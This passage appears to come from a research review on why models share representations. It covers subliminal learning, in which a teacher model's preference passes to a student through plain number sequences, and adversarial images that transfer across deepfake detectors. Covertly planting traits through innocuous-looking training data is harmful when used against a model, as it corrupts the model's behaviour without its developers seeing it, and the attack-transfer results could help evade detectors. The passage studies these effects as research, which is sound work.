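If t = (0.1, 0) and the student's update is u = (0.02, 0.03), the squared distance between the student and the teacher falls from 0.0100 to 0.0073. The student moves towards the teacher because its update lies partly along t, and so it picks up some of the teacher's preference. If the student started from different weights, t would have no particular connection with cats, and this argument would give no reason to expect transfer.

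Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the same process in terms of activations. They found that the instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, and that training on the numbers gives the student a similar vector. The vector makes a model talk about cats, but it also has side effects peculiar to that model, such as making some numbers slightly more likely. Only these side effects show up in the number sequences. In one test, steering a model with its own vector for a trait helped it predict numbers it had produced under that trait, but steering OLMo this way made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

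Neither the world nor the training task determines which numbers a model should associate with cats, so even models that had converged on the same representation of the world could differ in these associations. If subliminal learning fails between two models, they differ in such incidental associations, but they could still represent cats in the same way.

### Is a common base necessary?

Several later experiments support the original finding. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student with the same base model learned from its answers. In the stronger of two experiments, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8 per cent. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, while its control scored 9.3 per cent.

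*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a weak effect across model families. After training on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000. Ancestry may not explain the whole gap, because Llama may be less prone to subliminal learning from any teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found none in Llama 3.1 with its standard method, even though teacher and student had the same base model.

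*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) provides the most systematic test. It used small language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. Control students learned from numbers generated by a model without the teacher's preference for an animal. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students, in percentage points.

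| Models | Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
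| OLMo | Training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

If the teacher's preference had no effect, the share in the third column would rarely exceed 6 per cent. A common base therefore makes subliminal learning much stronger but is not necessary for it. In OLMo, sharing the training text appears to matter at least as much as sharing the starting weights.

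The weak transfer between unrelated models may occur because models that learn from similar text pick up some of the same links between numbers and animals. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Pythia students with the same base as their teacher still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5 to 36 per cent. These experiments don't establish that unrelated models share such links. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at modelling language.

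Tang and colleagues also trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Students acquired the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and having the same base gave no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, so the student can learn the preference from them. When the researchers removed animal names from the training signal, the transfer from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one almost disappeared. Teachers can also pass on a bias to students from other model families through ordinary prose. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) attributes this to the text's meaning and distinguishes it from subliminal learning.

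### Design, pretraining and data in deepfake detectors

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separately measured how design, pretraining and training data affect the transfer of adversarial examples. They trained 60 networks to distinguish real faces from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images. They then altered 2,000 manipulated images to make each network classify them as real, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, and tested the altered images on the other 59 networks.

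Mamede and colleagues used AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT, which searches for changes that still work after slight rotation, shifting, rescaling and noise. To isolate each factor, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that didn't, holding the other factors fixed. The table shows how many percentage points the attack's success rate rose when the detectors shared each factor.

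| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of manipulated images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the broad type of design (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

These are large effects, since the average success rate across all pairs was only 7.2 per cent for AutoAttack and 19.5 per cent for CW-EOT. The attacks may differ because slight rotations and noise disrupt fine pixel patterns that work on only one design, so CW-EOT has to rely more on patterns that different designs learn from the same data.

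Detectors with the same design and the same pretraining probably began from the same weights, which may explain part of the effect of sharing a design. Common starting weights can't fully explain the effect of shared pretraining under CW-EOT, because 750 of the 870 comparisons behind that figure involved two different designs, which can't start from the same weights. Even if shared pretraining had raised success by the maximum of 100 points in each of the other 120 comparisons, it would still have had to raise success by an average of more than 8 points in these 750. Networks of different designs therefore become vulnerable to the same attacks partly because they learned from the same images and labels.

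Mamede and colleagues also estimated how well an attacker could do without any source that had the target's design or its full set of manipulated images. An attacker who could pick the most successful altered version of each image from all remaining sources would have an average success rate of 64.5 per cent. The sources could still share the target's pretraining, and all the detectors learned from images derived from one collection of faces, so this success may not reflect weaknesses common to all detectors. The researchers trained each detector only once, so they could not measure how much the results depend on chance.

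### Can shared text explain agreement between language models?

Murphy and Brostow tested whether word statistics account for the agreement between language models' lens vectors. Each lens vector points in the direction that most raises a word's score. Between models from different families, the CKA of these vectors was 0.78 in late layers. Murphy and Brostow then predicted how similar each model makes each pair of words, using how often the words occur together in Wikipedia text and the words' GloVe vectors, which are built from such counts. After they removed what these two sources could predict, the remaining similarities still had a CKA of 0.72 between models.

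Simple word counts therefore explain little of the agreement. But language models also learn grammar, facts and longer patterns, and this control doesn't remove agreement that comes from training on similar text about the same things.

Word co-occurrence counts were more useful for steering. In the experiment that made Qwen3-VL name a different object in a photograph, rotated lens vectors succeeded 74 per cent of the time when Murphy and Brostow restricted them to 300 dimensions. Rotated GloVe vectors, which are built from co-occurrence counts and also have 300 dimensions, succeeded 51 per cent of the time. The counts therefore contain much of the structure needed for this test, though language models clearly add to it.

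It is also debatable whether word counts are a rival explanation. In the idealised argument of Huh and colleagues, models converge because their inner products come to match how often events occur together. Agreement between language models due only to co-occurrence would fit that account well. But the remaining CKA of 0.72 suggests that the models share structure that simple counts miss.

A similar design could also make language models alike. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models that process text from left to right had higher CKA with one another than with FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions. Design predicted agreement better than developer or data source did. However, neighbour overlap did not separate the models this way, and with so few models it is hard to distinguish the effect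 of design from that of training objective.

As the first section described, language models can have a higher CKA before training than after. *Convergence Without Understanding* attributes the remaining similarity to shared design and shared data. But training may have erased the initial similarity and created a new one, so comparing CKA before and after training doesn't show how much of the final similarity was learned. For lens vectors, training raised agreement. Their CKA fell from 0.78 to 0.57 when Murphy and Brostow randomised all of the language models' weights except those in the input and output layers and the final normalisation.

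### Image classifiers that never saw text

Image classifiers provide a stronger test, because any geometry they share with language models can't come from training on the same text. Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models with 19 vision transformers trained only to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The transformers were trained with numbers as class labels, and the class names were used only afterwards, to match each class with a word in the language models. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between the two kinds of model on nearly 600 class names and tested them on 120 others, leaving close relatives of the test classes out of the fitting.

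Transfer worked in both directions for all 437 model pairs. A language model's rotated vector for a word raised the matching class's score relative to the other classes by 3.1 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies its odds by about 20. A rotation fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect. Rotated vectors from the classifiers raised the scores of the matching words in language models by the same amount.

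The classifiers' own vectors raised the score by 13.5, so vectors from language models had only 23 per cent of that effect. Transfer in the other direction achieved 20 per cent. The best linear map raised these figures to 27 and 23 per cent. This suggests that the restriction to rotations isn't the main problem and that the models differ, at least in their linear structure.

Much of the shared structure was also coarse. About two thirds of the rise in a class's score also went to closely related classes, so a vector for one breed of dog would also raise the scores of other breeds. The intended class rose more than all the closely related classes in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance.

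These results are good evidence that text and labelled images lead models to partly similar structures. But the Platonic Representation Hypothesis also predicts that agreement grows with capability. When Murphy and Brostow used the best linear map to carry vectors into the classifiers, the average effect stayed between 3.4 and 4.0 for language models from 160 million to 32 billion parameters, so larger models brought little or no improvement.

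### Do human labels supply the shared structure?

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, so people chose the categories and based them on language. But the labels don't directly specify how the categories relate. Ordinary training penalizes a classifier equally for mistaking a husky for a wolf or for a teapot, so it has to learn from the photographs that huskies look more like wolves. The classifier could therefore get its list of concepts from the labels and learn the distances between them from the images.

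Murphy and Brostow tested whether labels are necessary, using 14 vision models from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families, which learn from images without labels. They added a linear classifier to each and compared the vision models with language models on 161 classes, using neighbour overlap corrected for chance.

| Vision models | Agreement of activations with language models | Agreement of lens vectors with language models |
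|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 0.227 | 0.245 |
| Trained without labels | 0.215 | 0.140 |

The activations agreed with language models almost as well without labels as with them, so labels are not the main source of that agreement. However, the researchers did use labels to choose which pictures to average to represent each class.

By contrast, the lens vectors' agreement was lower than the 0.174 that Murphy and Brostow obtained after replacing the DINO models' trained layers with random ones and refitting the classifier, and it declined as the models grew. Models that learn without labels can evidently arrange classes much as language models do, but this arrangement need not affect an added classifier's output in the same way. The low agreement may also be due to the test, because the DINO models' layers were never trained to prepare information for that classifier.

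CLIP and SigLIP2 learn from images paired with text, and their text encoders supply the vector for each word. Image encoders with random weights agreed with one another about as well as trained ones did when both used a trained text encoder, so the agreement came mainly from the text encoder.

The encoder of V-JEPA 2, a video model, learned without labels by predicting hidden parts of videos. Its developers added a classifier with four attention layers and trained it to recognise 174 actions. V-JEPA 2's lens vectors agreed with those of two fully supervised video models as strongly as those two agreed with each other, and steering worked in both directions. An encoder can thus pass this test without learning from labels if the classifier on top is complex enough. But all three models' classifiers learned the same human labels, and the comparison did not involve language models.

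Researchers could test the role of labels directly by letting an algorithm group unlabelled photographs, training a classifier on the group numbers, and naming the groups only afterwards. If language models could still steer the classifier, human categories would not be the source of the shared structure. Researchers could also train a classifier on arbitrary classes that each mix, for example, some huskies with some teapots. If labels supply the structure, that classifier should agree far less with language models.

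### An experiment that would separate the causes

A full test would start from models that share as little as possible and add one common factor at a time:

1. Train several models from different random weights, without distillation, on data with no documents or images in common.
2. Train further sets of models that share just one factor: starting weights, data, labels, design or training objective.
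3. Fit the same kind of map between every pair, using varied inputs, and test it on new inputs and new concepts.
4. Repeat the measurements with untrained models and with mismatched pairs.
5. Repeat the whole experiment at several model sizes.

Comparing transfer in step 1 with transfer in each set in step 2 would show how much that set's factor contributes. If transfer in step 1 stayed well above the controls and improved with size, convergence would be the best explanation. The data would have to come from different kinds of source, not just different documents, because two halves of the web contain the same writing habits.

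Tang and colleagues come close to this design, since they varied starting weights, data order, training text, size and architecture. But they measured only whether a preference passes through a teacher's outputs, not whether a map can carry embeddings or steering vectors between models. Such an experiment can also easily go wrong. They found that a published set of Pythia models, supposedly trained from different starting weights, had all used the same ones, and they had to train replacements.

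The satellite encoders of Gokmen and colleagues, described in the section on unpaired translation, come close in another way. One encoder learned from optical images and the other from radar images of the same places, so neither text nor a common type of image could have made them alike. Maps fitted on true pairs still matched new images far more often than chance, so the two encoders seem to have learned some common structure from the places themselves. But the encoders matched much better when Gokmen and colleagues trained them together.
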